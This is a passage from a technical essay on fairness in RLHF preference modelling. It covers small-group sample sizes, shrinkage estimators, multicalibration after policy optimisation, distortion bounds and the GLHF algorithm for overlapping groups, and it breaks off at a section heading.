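The independence assumption is clearly wrong for some combinations. It predicts 12 Hispanic participants born in Latin America and the Caribbean, but the real number could be as high as 122. Several other groups are within one person of the threshold, and the 104 participants who completed only the survey can't contribute comparisons. Still, 13 of the 35 categories have fewer than 100 people, so no intersection that includes one of them can reach 100.

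A category can also be narrower than its name suggests. Of the 50 PRISM participants born in the Middle East, 94% came from Israel, so a result for this group is weak evidence about the rest of the region. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their study lacks the statistical power to test so many sparse combinations.

Community Alignment has 2.4 times as many raters as PRISM, so a group needs to make up only 2.8% of raters to reach 100, compared with 6.7% in PRISM. That helps with two-way groups, but a typical three-way group is still too small.

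### The responses must differ in ways that divide the groups

Even a large group of raters can't reveal a disagreement if the two replies in every pair are alike on the point they disagree about. Suppose religious and secular raters see two secular replies to a message about bereavement. They may well choose the same one, and a preference model will look accurate for both groups. The model could still be badly wrong when one reply mentions faith and the other doesn't.

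Zhang and colleagues found that this is a common problem. They surveyed 15,000 people in five countries, using responses written to express different values, and found wide disagreement within every country. They then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and collected ordinary responses in sets of four. Only 15% of the sets included a response that favoured traditional values. Asking a model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised this to 60%.

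They also tested how this affects training. A language model acted as the rater and always chose the response that better matched a given set of values, such as traditional ones. Models fine-tuned on its choices between PRISM's original responses barely moved towards those values. With the more varied responses, the fine-tuned models matched the values better than the original models did about 70% to 90% of the time. The simulated rater's preferences were fixed, so the responses must have caused the difference. Community Alignment generates its responses in this more varied way.

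### Borrowing information from other groups

A developer doesn't have to estimate each group's rate from its own raters alone. She can use shrinkage, which moves each group's average towards the population's:

estimate = ω × group average + (1 − ω) × population average,

where ω = τ² / (τ² + V).

V is the sampling variance of the group's average, and τ² is the variance of the true rates across groups. The more raters a group has, the smaller V is and the closer the estimate stays to the group's own average. With few raters, the estimate moves most of the way to the population average.

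For the 15 raters with ten comparisons each, the standard error of their average is about 0.08. If true rates vary across groups with a standard deviation of 0.1, the weight ω on the group's own average is 0.62. If these raters choose the longer reply 20% of the time, compared with 60% in the population, the estimate is 0.62 × 0.2 + 0.38 × 0.6, or 0.35.

Across all groups of this size, shrinkage reduces the typical error from 0.08 to 0.06. But if this group's true rate is 0.2, shrinkage doubles its typical error from 0.08 to 0.16. Shrinkage increases the expected squared error for any group whose true rate has a squared distance from the population's rate of more than 2τ² + V. Here that means a distance of more than 0.16, and about one group in ten would be that far away if the true rates followed a bell curve.

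Shrinkage minimises the average error, partly by allowing large errors for groups that are both small and unusual. This conflicts with the purpose of multicalibration, which is to limit the error in every group.

A multilevel model can shrink an intersection's average towards a better target than the population average. It estimates the effects of gender, age and education from all raters, then adds them up to predict the intersection's average, and uses that prediction as the target. The estimate for women over 65 without a degree then draws on ratings from other women, other older people and other non-graduates. This works well when the effects of the attributes roughly add up, as they did in the safety ratings that Homan and colleagues studied.

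The model works badly when the separate effects of attributes such as gender and age don't explain the differences between cells. In the earlier four-cell example, both effects are zero, so the model shrinks all four cells towards 0.5. With few raters per cell, it would hide much of the disagreement that an intersectional audit is supposed to find.

### Shrinking corrections for individual raters

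*PEBS* applies shrinkage to individual raters in PRISM. It keeps the ordinary reward model described earlier and corrects for the way each person uses the 0–100 scale:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset + noise.

The method first fits a separate slope and offset for each rater. It then estimates how much the true slopes and offsets vary between raters by subtracting the variance expected from noise. Finally, it shrinks each rater's slope and offset towards the population's values using the formula above. Under the paper's variance estimates, a rater with six scored responses keeps about 56% of her own offset, and one with 30 keeps about 86%.

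The table gives the typical error in predicting scores that were held out from the fit, for 1,394 participants.

| Correction | Error (points out of 100) | Change from pooled |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.13 | +6.3% |
| Same slope and offset for everyone | 25.52 | – |
| Separate fit for each rater | 23.73 | −7.02% |
| Separate fit with shrinkage | 23.33 | −8.58% |

Most of the improvement comes from fitting raters separately, and shrinkage adds about 1.6 percentage points. In a stricter test that held out whole conversations, the total improvement fell to 5.88%. Another method, which groups raters around learned prototypes, achieved 8.13% in that test but needs more computation when in use.

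The correction increased the error for 392 participants, or 28.1%. It also needs at least five scores from each rater. With about three scores per rater, it did worse than the pooled correction, so a developer can't rely on it for new users.

The results reflect how people use the scale more than what they prefer. Shrinking the offsets alone gave an improvement of 7.46%, and an offset cancels when we compare two responses for the same rater. A positive slope affects the predicted probability but can't change which response has the higher score, so accuracy on pairs was 68.34% both before and after the shrinkage correction. If the reward model favours detailed replies and a rater prefers concise ones, the method can make the model less confident about her choices but won't reverse its prediction.

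*PEBS* also tested whether demographic attributes could replace the individual corrections. It compared the fitted slopes and offsets across six attributes. Only the link between gender and offset remained significant after correction for multiple tests, and gender explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. This supports the view that how people use a scale depends more on individual differences than on broad categories, but the test didn't cover intersections of attributes or which responses people prefer.

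Shrinkage can create a group-level error that separate fits would avoid. Suppose every member of a group has scored six responses and has a true offset 20 points below the population's. Separate fits are noisy, but their errors largely cancel across the group. Shrinkage moves each member's estimated offset about 9 points towards the population's on average, so the group's average prediction is about 9 points too high. The model may be more accurate than separate fits for the typical rater but still fail multiaccuracy for this group.

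*PEBS* proves a guarantee for a version of its slope correction, but the guarantee covers the average error across raters, so it doesn't rule out such failures. The paper recommends auditing minority raters when their more extreme views matter.

### Sharing features between groups' reward models

*SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) borrows information earlier, while training the reward model. The paper compares this method with Chakraborty and colleagues' approach of training a separate reward model for each group. When the film-review experiment was repeated with different group sizes, the results came close to parity only once the minority supplied about 20% of the data.

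A separate model for each group has to learn how much the group values each feature of a response, and there may be thousands of features. Mukherjee and colleagues instead learn a small number of shared traits from everybody's comparisons, then give each group its own weights on these traits. With 4,096 features and eight traits, for example, a group's own comparisons would only have to determine eight weights. In tests on film reviews, mathematical reasoning and dialogue, this approach worked better for small minorities than separate models did, with gains of up to 20% in win rate.

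The savings depend on the group sharing traits with others. The theory requires each group's weights to be non-negative and add up to 1, so every group's taste must be a weighted average of the shared traits. If only one small group values a certain trait, the model still has to learn it from that group's few comparisons. The method also assumes every rater belongs to exactly one known group, so it doesn't directly apply to overlapping groups.

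### Recruiting more raters, and weighting them

Recruiting more people is the only way to learn about an unusual group without assuming it resembles others. To get a margin of ±0.05 when ρ = 0.3, a developer needs about 130 raters from the group, each making 19 comparisons. If the group makes up 1% of the population, a random sample would need about 13,000 people to include that many, almost nine times as many as PRISM has.

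Recruiting directly from each of the 12 combinations of age and ethnicity in DICES-350 would take about 1,560 raters, roughly as many as PRISM has. Doing the same for all 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no attributes would take about 133,000.

Oversampling changes the mix of raters, so a reward model trained on the raw data would give the group too much influence compared with its share of users. The usual remedy is to weight each rater by

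share of users in her group / share of raters in her group.

Suppose a group makes up 1% of users, and the developer recruits 150 of its members in a pool of 1,500. Each member gets a weight of 0.1, and everyone else gets 1.1. Unequal weights make population averages less precise. The equivalent number of equally weighted raters is (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights), which here is 1,376. The developer loses about 8% of the effective sample size for the population but has ten times as many raters from the small group as a proportional sample would include.

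Weighting can also correct for a group that is underrepresented in the data, but it adds no information about that group. If people over 65 made up 20% of users, each of PRISM's 106 participants in that age group would get a weight of 2.8. They would have more influence on the pooled model, but the margin of error for older people would still depend on 106 raters.

A model that is accurate in every group depends less on these weights. If its average error is at most 0.05 in each of several non-overlapping groups that cover all users, its average error is also at most 0.05 for any mixture of those groups, provided that the people within each group stay the same. The developer therefore doesn't need to know the mixture in advance.

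Kirk and colleagues tested how the choice of raters affects other people. They repeatedly drew samples of PRISM participants, selected the chatbot that each sample rated highest, and measured how the wider population had rated it. In the US data, samples of 100 White participants appeared to choose better chatbots for the population as a whole than samples of 100 representative participants did, but their choices were worse for non-White participants.

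Weights based on age or ethnicity can't correct for every difference between raters and users. PRISM's participants speak English, use the internet comfortably and take part in paid online studies. If people over 65 who sign up to Prolific have different preferences from others their age, giving the 106 older participants more weight will only make the model match older Prolific users more closely.

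## Does the guarantee survive when a policy is optimised against the reward?

The guarantee generally doesn't survive optimisation. A multicalibrated preference model is calibrated for each group on responses like those the raters compared, but training moves the policy towards high-scoring responses that may have been rare in those comparisons. The guarantee carries over only if the family of groups can express how training changed the mix of responses.

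### The new error is the old error, reweighted

Suppose each case in the audit data consists of a rater, a prompt x, a response a from the starting policy, and a reference response to the same prompt from some fixed source. We always list the policy's response first, so Y is 1 when it wins and f is the predicted probability that it wins. Define the ratio

w(x,a) = new policy's probability of a, given x / starting policy's probability of a, given x.

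It is above 1 for responses that training made more common. For any set of cases S, such as a group or a slice,

error on the new policy = average over S of w × (f − Y) / average over S of w,

where both averages use the old data. This assumes that the prompts and raters stay the same, that a rater judges a response the same way whichever policy wrote it, and that the starting policy can produce everything the new one produces. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, use the same identity to retrain reward models. In their data both responses in a pair come from the policy, so the weight is a product of two such ratios.

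As an example, take older raters and the cases with a prediction of 0.7. Suppose these raters choose the policy's response 80% of the time on coding prompts and 60% on medical prompts. If the topics are equally common in this slice, the model is calibrated there. Now suppose training makes such responses 1.69 times as common on medical prompts, but only 0.41 times as common on coding prompts. The win rate among older raters becomes

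(0.41 × 0.8 + 1.69 × 0.6) / (0.41 + 1.69) = 0.64,

so a slice that had no error before training is now off by 0.06.

### Selection that multicalibration covers

If w depends only on the group and the predicted value, it is constant within each slice and cancels from the formula, so each slice's error is unchanged. If every slice's error was within α, the error of any new mixture of slices is too.

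Suppose a system shows the policy's response when f is at least 0.8 and the reference otherwise. In every group, the average prediction for the policy responses it shows will still match their win rate. Multiaccuracy would not guarantee this, because the filter could keep a group's overestimates and drop the underestimates that cancelled them out.

Filtering magnifies any error that the guarantee allows. If a group's ECE is 0.02 and the filter keeps 5% of its cases, the error among those cases can be as high as 0.02 / 0.05 = 0.4. The weights also depend on the prompt if the system keeps drawing new responses until one passes, because each passing response then gets more weight on prompts where few responses pass.

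### Why training and best-of-n go further

When KL-regularised training succeeds completely, w equals exp(r(x,a)/β) divided by a constant for the prompt. The odds f/(1 − f) equal exp(r(x,a) − r(x,reference)), so we can rewrite the ratio as

w = (f/(1 − f))^(1/β) × c(x),

where c(x) depends only on the prompt. Multicalibration covers the first factor but not c(x), unless the family contains groups of prompts that track it.

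The weights in the example come from this formula with β = 1. The starting policy was equally likely to produce either of two responses, with predictions of 0.7 and 0.9 on coding prompts and 0.7 and 0.3 on medical prompts. Training therefore moves the policy away from the 0.7 response on coding prompts and towards it on medical ones. With β = 0.1, the policy almost never produces the 0.7 response on coding prompts, and the win rate among older raters falls to 0.60.

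The problem is worse when both responses in a pair come from the new policy. The prediction depends on the difference between their scores, but the weight depends on the sum. A pair scored 5 and 4 has the same prediction as a pair scored 1 and 0, yet with β = 1 and the same prompt, training multiplies its weight by about 3,000 relative to the other pair's. Bai and colleagues found that their preference models became less accurate when both responses scored highly, partly, they note, because such responses have similar scores, which makes them hard to tell apart.

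Best-of-n sampling draws n responses from the starting policy and returns the one with the highest score. Its weights are

w = n × u^(n−1),

where u is the share of the starting policy's responses to the same prompt that score lower. With n = 16, a response at the 95th percentile for its prompt gets a weight of 7.4, and one at the 50th gets 0.0005. Two responses with the same prediction can easily have such different ranks. *InfAlign* (2024) scored 100 responses to each of ten prompts with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness data, and the relation between score and rank varied from prompt to prompt.

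A developer can estimate c(x) and u before training by sampling from the starting policy, without collecting new human choices, and could then add groups such as "older raters, with a response in the top tenth for its prompt". For best-of-n, narrow bands of u would make w nearly constant within each slice, so the guarantee would carry over almost unchanged. This follows from the formula, not from an experiment.

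It also assumes that f comes from the score the policy maximises. If she has corrected the probabilities so that they vary by rater or no longer fit a single score, she has to train the policy on something else, and the weights are then not a function of the corrected prediction.

### Results for shifted populations

Statisticians call it covariate shift when the mix of cases changes but the outcome rate for each kind of case does not. Kim, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *Universal adaptability*, studied this problem for surveys. They allow the family to contain functions c that give each case a weight, instead of only marking it as in or out of a group. If the average of c × (f − Y) is within α of zero on the old population, then

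error on the new population ≤ α + average of |w − c|.

As with proxy groups, replacing w with c changes the average of w × (f − Y) by at most the average of |w − c|. If w is close to a weighted sum of several functions in the family, the same argument works with α multiplied by the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients.

Keeping averages accurate after the shift needs only multiaccuracy, as *HappyMap* (2023) points out. For an average within one group g, the family must contain functions close to g × w, where w is the density ratio. Preserving multicalibration itself requires a stronger condition. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives the usual one, that multiplying any function in the family by w gives another function in the family. *Multicalibration Boosting* (2026) also includes a theorem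 on transferring multicalibration under covariate shift.

Kim and colleagues tested the idea by predicting 15-year death rates in one US health survey, where the overall rate was 17.6%, from a model trained on another, where it was 27.7%. An ordinary random forest's estimate of the target rate was off by 1.1 percentage points, and the corrected one's by 0.5. The correction reduced the error in 11 of 12 demographic groups, but for people over 75 the error rose from 0.5 to 2.2 points. In a second test, on voting, they simulated more extreme shifts. A correction based on decision trees worked well when the shift also followed a decision tree, but left considerable errors when it followed a logistic formula.

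In reward-model training, the developer has both policies, so she can compute w exactly for any response, which survey researchers cannot do. But she doesn't know w until training ends. If she then corrects the reward model to cover that w and trains the policy again, she gets a different policy and a different w. None of these theorems guarantees that repeating this process will converge.

The size of the ratios is a bigger obstacle. The KL divergence between the new and old policies is the average of log w over the new policy's responses. At a divergence of 10, a typical new response is around e¹⁰, or 22,000, times as likely as under the old policy, so tens of thousands of old comparisons may include only a few like it. Bai and colleagues describe divergences below 100 as typical of their training. Best-of-n is much less of a problem, because reweighting for it divides the effective number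 of comparisons by only n²/(2n − 1), which is about 8 for n = 16.

Ackermann and colleagues ran into this problem when they reweighted old comparisons to retrain a reward model during policy training. Their error bound grows in proportion to the largest weight, so they limited the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, which turns a ratio of 1,000 into 1.007. On a summarisation task, their method still increased the policy's win rate against reference summaries from 62.9% to 73.6%, as judged by a larger reward model standing in for people. However, much of the gain may have come from measuring drift from the previous round's policy instead of the original one. In a single-run comparison, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 68.6% after two rounds and 71.7% after three.

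Wu and colleagues also prove that a multicalibrated model can be nearly as accurate as possible on every shifted population at once. The family must satisfy the closure condition above and be rich enough to improve on a constant prediction wherever the best possible model can. Under these conditions, a model with m predicted values has a mean squared error within 3γ of the minimum if its average squared calibration gap is below γ⁶/(256m²). With ten values and γ = 0.1, the gap must be below 4 × 10⁻¹¹ to guarantee an error within 0.3 of the minimum. Always predicting one half already achieves this, with an error of 0.25, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful at this setting.

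People's judgements may change too, for instance if users grow tired of a style that raters once liked. For this case, Wu and colleagues let the family's functions depend on the outcome as well. If a model passes this stricter test, no rescaling of its predictions for the new population would improve them much. However, for some families no model can pass.

### One predictor for many decisions

A developer may not know in advance how people will use a preference model. One product might show a new response whenever it is more likely than not to beat the reference. In another, showing a bad response might be four times as harmful as withholding a good one, so that product should show a response only if its probability of winning is above 0.8.

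*Omnipredictors* (Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues, 2021) proved that one multicalibrated predictor can serve many such purposes. Let C be a class of rules that choose an action for each case, and let the loss depend on the action and the outcome. If the predictor is multicalibrated over C, we can treat its predictions as true probabilities, pick the action with the lowest expected loss, and do almost as well as the best rule in C. The same predictor works, without retraining, for every loss that is convex in the action and doesn't change too abruptly.

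The proof starts from the fact that multicalibration makes a rule's actions nearly uncorrelated with the outcomes among cases that share a prediction v. Since the loss is also convex, replacing the rule's actions in these cases with their average can't raise the loss by much. The rule then takes the same action in all of them, and because their outcome rate is v, no single action beats the one that is best for probability v.

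Gopalan and colleagues extend the result to groups. If the family contains every product of a group and a rule, the predictor competes with the best rule for each group separately, and each group can have its own loss. They also show that the theorem can fail for nonconvex losses. *From Pseudorandomness to Multi-Group Fairness and Back* (2023) describes a later version that covers such losses and needs only calibrated multiaccuracy for a suitably chosen family.

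Omniprediction's conditions fit a system that chooses between two existing responses, provided that new cases resemble the audit data. They don't fit policy training, because omniprediction takes the cases as given, and a policy writes the responses that make up the cases. As training changes those responses, the distribution of cases moves away from the one on which the predictor was calibrated, so the policy needs a separate guarantee.

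### Has anyone measured calibration during training?

A limited search found no study that measures a reward model's calibration for separate groups of raters before and after policy training. In the closest study found, *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, on maths problems. The reward was another model's estimate of the probability that an answer was correct. They calibrated this estimate on 1,024 answers written by four other models and did not recalibrate it afterwards.

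| Answers | Calibration error (ECE) |
|---|---|
| The answers used for calibration | 0.048 |
| The policy's own, during training on mixed problems | 0.074 |
| The policy's own, in a separate run on hard problems | 0.11 |

On the mixed problems, the average reward stayed 0.04 to 0.06 below the policy's true accuracy for all 100 training steps, so the policy did not learn to exploit the reward. A judge that used the same underlying model but took its scores directly from next-word probabilities had an ECE of 0.141. On hard problems, the average reward was 0.28, but only 17% of answers were correct. Multicalibration over groups of prompts should catch this kind of failure, since the reward was slightly too low overall but much too high on hard problems.

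Better calibration didn't clearly produce a better policy. Final accuracy was 76.8% with the calibrated reward and 75.5% with the other judge, a difference within the noise. *SWE-RM* (2025), a paper on coding agents, argues that a reward's calibration error biases the policy's updates, but an error that is the same for every response to a prompt cancels, because training compares responses to the same prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor also tested their own company's model, with only one run per reward. They measured whether answers were right, so their experiment doesn't involve disagreement between raters.

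The best evidence on human preferences is older and comes from Bai and colleagues, who had crowdworkers compare versions of a policy from different stages of training. The preference model predicted much larger improvements than the crowdworkers' choices showed. Much of the discrepancy arose because the model had scored single replies added to existing conversations, while the crowdworkers talked to the new policies from the start. The researchers also trained two preference models on different halves of the data and optimised a policy against one of them. Both models showed about the same improvement up to about 150,000 training samples, but after that the one used for training gave higher scores. They did not break any of these results down by group.

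### Auditing again after training

The direct solution is to collect fresh comparisons of the new policy's responses and repeat the audit, which doesn't require knowing w or having it in the family.

Bai and colleagues call such tests slow and costly. They collected 22,000 comparisons in about five weeks while updating their policies roughly weekly. At that pace, it would take almost three weeks to collect the 12,300 comparisons needed to check one group with 6% of the population, and eleven weeks to collect the 48,900 needed for every conjunction of ten attributes down to that size. Both figures assume independent comparisons. To check the one group, it would be cheaper to recruit about 130 raters directly from it, as in the earlier calculation.

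A developer can save money by auditing only the final policy and concentrating on groups that nearly failed before or whose typical prompts changed most in training. She should keep comparing new responses with a fixed reference, because training tends to make a policy's responses less varied, and two responses from the new policy may be too alike to reveal a disagreement between groups. Bai and colleagues partly addressed this loss of variety by collecting data from several versions of the policy at once.

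Fresh comparisons are also good training data. In a controlled test, Bai and colleagues trained one preference model on 44,000 comparisons of the original model's responses, and another on the same number of comparisons from a mixture that included later policies' responses. Crowdworkers preferred the policy trained with the second preference model. But if the developer uses the audit data to improve the reward and then trains again, the audit no longer applies to the policy she uses. She has to hold some raters back for the last round and have them talk to the final policy from the start of a conversation, since its earlier replies affect what people ask next.

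## Can the policy itself be guaranteed for every overlapping group?

For a single prompt with a fixed list of responses, a developer can train one policy that guarantees every overlapping group, on average, at least a known fraction of the benefit that the best fixed choice for that group would give it. The method needs no reward model, because it works directly from users' comparisons. It did well in two small experiments, but its proof requires far more users than those experiments had.

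### Choices don't show how much people care

Suppose 17% of users find reply A extremely useful and reply B useless, while everyone else finds B slightly useful and A useless. On a scale from 0 to 1, A is worth 1 to the minority, and B is worth 0.1 to the majority. Averaged over all users, A is worth 0.17 and B only 0.083.

Suppose each user follows her own Bradley–Terry model, with β[u(a) − u(b)] in place of the score difference. Here u is how much a response is worth to her (its utility), and β measures how reliably her choices follow utilities. (Earlier, β stood for the penalty on drift in policy training.) With β = 4, the minority chooses A 98% of the time and the majority chooses it 40% of the time. Overall, A wins half of all comparisons, even though A is worth twice as much as B on average. If we swapped the two labels, B would be the better reply and the win rate would still be one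 half.

A perfectly multicalibrated preference model can't resolve this, because it predicts how often people choose a response, not how much they benefit from it. In their survey of social choice, Halpern and colleagues show that the problem arises even with two responses and unlimited data, unless choice probabilities are a linear function of the difference in utility. They also note that one comparison per person isn't enough to distinguish a population that is indifferent between two responses from one evenly split between strong opposing views. Two comparisons per person are enough under mild conditions on the population, and the time people take to choose may also indicate how strongly they feel.

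### The best guarantee for a whole population

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, worked out how much benefit this ambiguity can cost. They treat a policy for one prompt as a lottery, a list of the probabilities with which users receive each response. A lottery's welfare is the average utility of the responses users receive from it. Its distortion is

welfare of the best fixed lottery / welfare of the lottery learned from comparisons,

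where the best lottery is the one we would choose if we knew everybody's utilities. A distortion of 2 means that users get half the benefit they could have had.

If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (β/2) × (e^β + 1) / (e^β − 1)

for every population and any number of responses. Recruiting more users doesn't help.

| β | Chance of choosing a response worth 1 over one worth 0 | D |
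|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 |
| 4 | 98% | 2.07 |
| 4.6 | 99% | 2.34 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 |

The limit gets worse as people choose more reliably, because a user who always picks the better response reveals nothing about how much better it is. A user who sometimes errs will err more often when the difference is small, so the error rate indicates the size of the difference.

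D comes from the way a user's margin, the chance that she chooses the better response minus the chance that she chooses the other, depends on the difference in utility. With β = 4, a utility difference of 1 gives a margin of 0.964, and a difference of 0.1 gives 0.20. For very small differences, the margin per unit of utility is about 2, which is 2 / 0.964 = 2.07 times what it is at a difference of 1. Mild preferences can therefore count for up to D times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

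The proof that no method can do better extends the example to many replies. One reply is like A, and all the others are like B. Every comparison is then a fair coin toss, so a learner can find the reply like A only by luck. With 100 replies, a learner that picks one at random has a distortion of about 2.03. This approaches 2.07 as we add replies and make the majority's preference weaker.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) achieves this limit. Two lotteries each draw a response, users choose between the two draws, and the goal is to find a lottery that no other lottery beats on average. In the earlier example where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, this lottery gives each response a probability of one third. Because the NLHF lottery at least ties with the best lottery, and choices can exaggerate mild preferences by at most a factor of D, its welfare is at least 1/D of the best lottery's.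 The result still holds if both lotteries have to stay within a given KL divergence of the starting policy.

Ordinary RLHF has weaker guarantees than NLHF. Gölz and colleagues constructed cases in which its distortion grows exponentially with β when the policy's drift is limited. Those cases require the comparisons to come from a very different mix of responses than the starting policy produces. *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) showed that when the two mixes match, RLHF with capped rewards has distortion at most proportional to β, as NLHF does, though the constant may be larger.

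All of these results are about average welfare over the whole population, so a lottery can meet the bound while giving almost nothing to a group with unusual tastes.

### A user in several groups still gets one response

*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the NLHF guarantee to overlapping groups. The setting has one prompt, m candidate responses and K groups that the developer lists in advance, and every user belongs to at least one group. The system can see which groups a user belongs to, both in training and in use, as a chatbot with user accounts might. Each of T randomly sampled users makes one comparison.

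The policy can give different lotteries to users with different group memberships. The aim is a distortion of about D or less in every group, measured against the best fixed lottery for that group's members. Multi-group learning sets a similar standard for classifiers, which must perform about as well as the best rule for each group.

A policy can do better than this benchmark. If half of all users want only A and the other half want only B, any fixed lottery satisfies users half the time. A policy that depends on which half a user belongs to can satisfy everyone, so its distortion for the whole population is 0.5.

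The developer could run NLHF on each group separately if the groups didn't overlap, but the solutions for overlapping groups can conflict. Suppose four in five women are under 65 and want reply A, while everyone over 65 wants reply B. The best single reply is then A for women and B for people over 65. If women make up two thirds of people over 65 and the policy gives them A, only a third of people over 65 get the reply they want, so the distortion for that group is 3. Giving these women B would have served both groups well, but with hundreds of groups there is no obvious rule for deciding which group's solution takes priority.

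The developer could instead solve a separate problem for each combination of group memberships. Twenty groups can have up to 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million, and each comparison would help with only one of those problems. Some families of groups have far fewer combinations. For example, groups defined by conjunctions of ten yes-or-no attributes have only 1,024, but many of these combinations would still contain few users.

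### How GLHF learns

Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) avoids separate problems for each combination by keeping one specialist per group. A specialist consists of a lottery for its group, a weight that determines its influence, and two learning rates. All specialists start with the same lottery and the same weight. For each user in the training sample, the algorithm does the following:

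1. Average the lotteries of the specialists for her groups, each weighted by its weight times its learning rate for weights. The result is the current policy for her.
2. Show her two responses and record which one she chooses.
3. Give the winner a score proportional to the loser's probability under the current policy, and give the loser a negative score proportional to the winner's probability.
4. Raise the weight of each of her groups' specialists if its lottery has a positive average score, and lower it if the average is negative.
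5. Shift each of those lotteries towards the winner and away from the loser, then pull it back if it has drifted too far from the starting lottery.

To see the steps in numbers, take a woman over 65 who belongs to no other group, and suppose there are only two replies. The women's specialist gives A a probability of 0.8 and has a weight of 0.2. The specialist for people over 65 gives A a probability of 0.2 and has a weight of 0.6. Both have a learning rate of 0.5 for weights, so the current policy gives her A with probability

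(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.2) / 0.8 = 0.35.

She chooses A, so A scores 0.65 and B scores −0.35. The women's lottery has an average score of 0.8 × 0.65 − 0.2 × 0.35 = 0.45, and the other lottery has an average score of −0.15. Multiplying each weight by 1 + 0.5 × its lottery's average score raises the women's weight from 0.2 to 0.245 and lowers the other from 0.6 to 0.555.

The two weights still add up to 0.8, because the current policy's own average score is always exactly zero. To update the lotteries, GLHF multiplies each reply's probability by exp(learning rate × score) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With a learning rate of 0.1 for this step, the probability of A rises from 0.80 to about 0.82 in the women's lottery and from 0.20 to about 0.22 in the other. (The learning rates shrink as a group accumulates scores, and a small correction then pulls its weight and lottery back towards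 their starting values.)

The algorithm saves the policy before each comparison, and the final policy is the average of all T saved versions. A new user doesn't have to make any comparisons. The system looks up her groups, picks one saved version at random and draws a response from the lottery that version gives her.

This protects every group because no fixed lottery can have a large advantage over the policy in any of them. A specialist that kept outperforming the policy within its group would keep gaining weight, but the total weight stays almost constant, so no specialist can outperform the policy by much. The shifts in step 5 ensure that no fixed lottery can outperform a group's specialist by much either.

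### What the theorem guarantees

The exploitability of a policy in a group is the largest average margin by which any fixed lottery beats it there. It can't exceed 1. Brodkey and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every group satisfies

exploitability ≤ 8√(RH / Tp) + 8RH / Tp,

where p is the group's mass, so Tp is the number of its members that we expect in the sample. The quantity H is

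τ + log[K(1 + ½ log(T + 1))] + log(2K/δ),

where τ is the permitted KL divergence from the starting lottery, and the middle term counts as 1 if it would be smaller. For large samples, the bound shrinks in proportion to √(1/(Tp)), like ordinary sampling error.

R depends on how the algorithm picks pairs. If it picks them uniformly at random, R is the number of possible pairs, m(m − 1)/2. If it draws one response from the current policy and the other uniformly from the rest, R is m − 1. For m = 100 responses, the second method reduces R from 4,950 to 99 because it uses fewer comparisons on responses the algorithm is unlikely to give anyone.

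The number of groups has little effect because it appears only inside logarithms. Going from six groups to the 59,049 conjunctions of ten attributes roughly triples H, so it takes about three times as many users to get the same bound for a group of a given size. Group size matters much more. A full intersection with 1/1,024 of the population needs about 200 times as many users as a group with 20%. The bound covers only the listed groups, so the developer has to list any intersections she wants to protect.

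So far, nothing requires choices to follow a Bradley–Terry model. That assumption enters only in the last step, which converts exploitability into welfare by the same argument as for NLHF:

group's welfare ≥ (welfare of its best fixed lottery) / D − (2/β) × exploitability bound.

As T grows, the last term vanishes and the guaranteed distortion in every group approaches D, which is 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.07 for β = 4. The conversion assumes that β is the same for everyone. In this model, a careless user with strong preferences can make the same choices as a careful user with mild ones.

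A policy can meet a guarantee in every group and still miss it for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common types of user, all of whom want reply A and get no value from reply B. One group contains types 1 and 2, and the other contains types 2 and 3. If the policy gives A only to type 2, half of each group gets the right reply, but only a third of the population does. The distortion is 2 in each group and 3 overall, because type 2 belongs to both groups. As with multicalibration, the fix is to include the whole population as one of the groups.

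### When groups help

In the worst case, knowing the groups doesn't help. Suppose the minority that loves one special reply is spread evenly over all the groups, so membership contains no information about taste. Every comparison is again a fair coin toss, whichever reply is special, and a policy that varies by group can't do better than a fixed lottery. The limit D therefore applies to each group however many users there are, even if the algorithm picks the pairs adaptively.

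Groups whose members largely agree get a much stronger guarantee. Let the residual be the average utility that a group's members would get from their individual favourites, minus the welfare of the group's best fixed lottery. Once the sample is large enough to make exploitability negligible,

group's welfare ≥ welfare of its best fixed lottery − (D − 1) × residual.

Suppose the members' favourites are worth 0.80 on average and the best fixed lottery gives them 0.75. With β = 4, the policy's welfare is at least 0.75 − 1.07 × 0.05, or about 0.70, so its distortion is at most 1.08 instead of 2.07. If everyone in the group has the same favourite and the limit on drift allows the policy to always give it, the residual is zero and the guaranteed distortion approaches 1.

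The developer therefore has a reason to choose groups by taste, such as "prefers short answers", if the system records it. Splitting groups more finely can reduce the residual, but it also reduces each group's mass, which worsens the bound on exploitability.

### A possible route through a preference model

GLHF doesn't produce a preference model, but we can use the same definitions to see what one would have to satisfy. Suppose a developer has a preference model that takes group memberships as input. For each combination of memberships, she could compute the NLHF lottery from the predicted win rates. According to the model, no fixed response would beat this policy. In reality, the margin of a response a over the policy in any group would be at most

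2 × average over the group of [sum over b of π(b) × (p*(a,b) − f(a,b))],

where π(b) is the probability that the policy gives b, f is the predicted probability that a beats b, and p* is the true one.

To guarantee the policy itself for every group, the model's errors would have to average out in each group after we weight them by the policy's probabilities. Multiaccuracy for each pair isn't enough, because those probabilities vary with the predictions. The condition is closer to multicalibration, though it involves the predictions for all pairs at once. A rater-blind model generally can't meet it when groups disagree. Brodkey and colleagues don't propose or test this approach.

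### Coffee and blue skies

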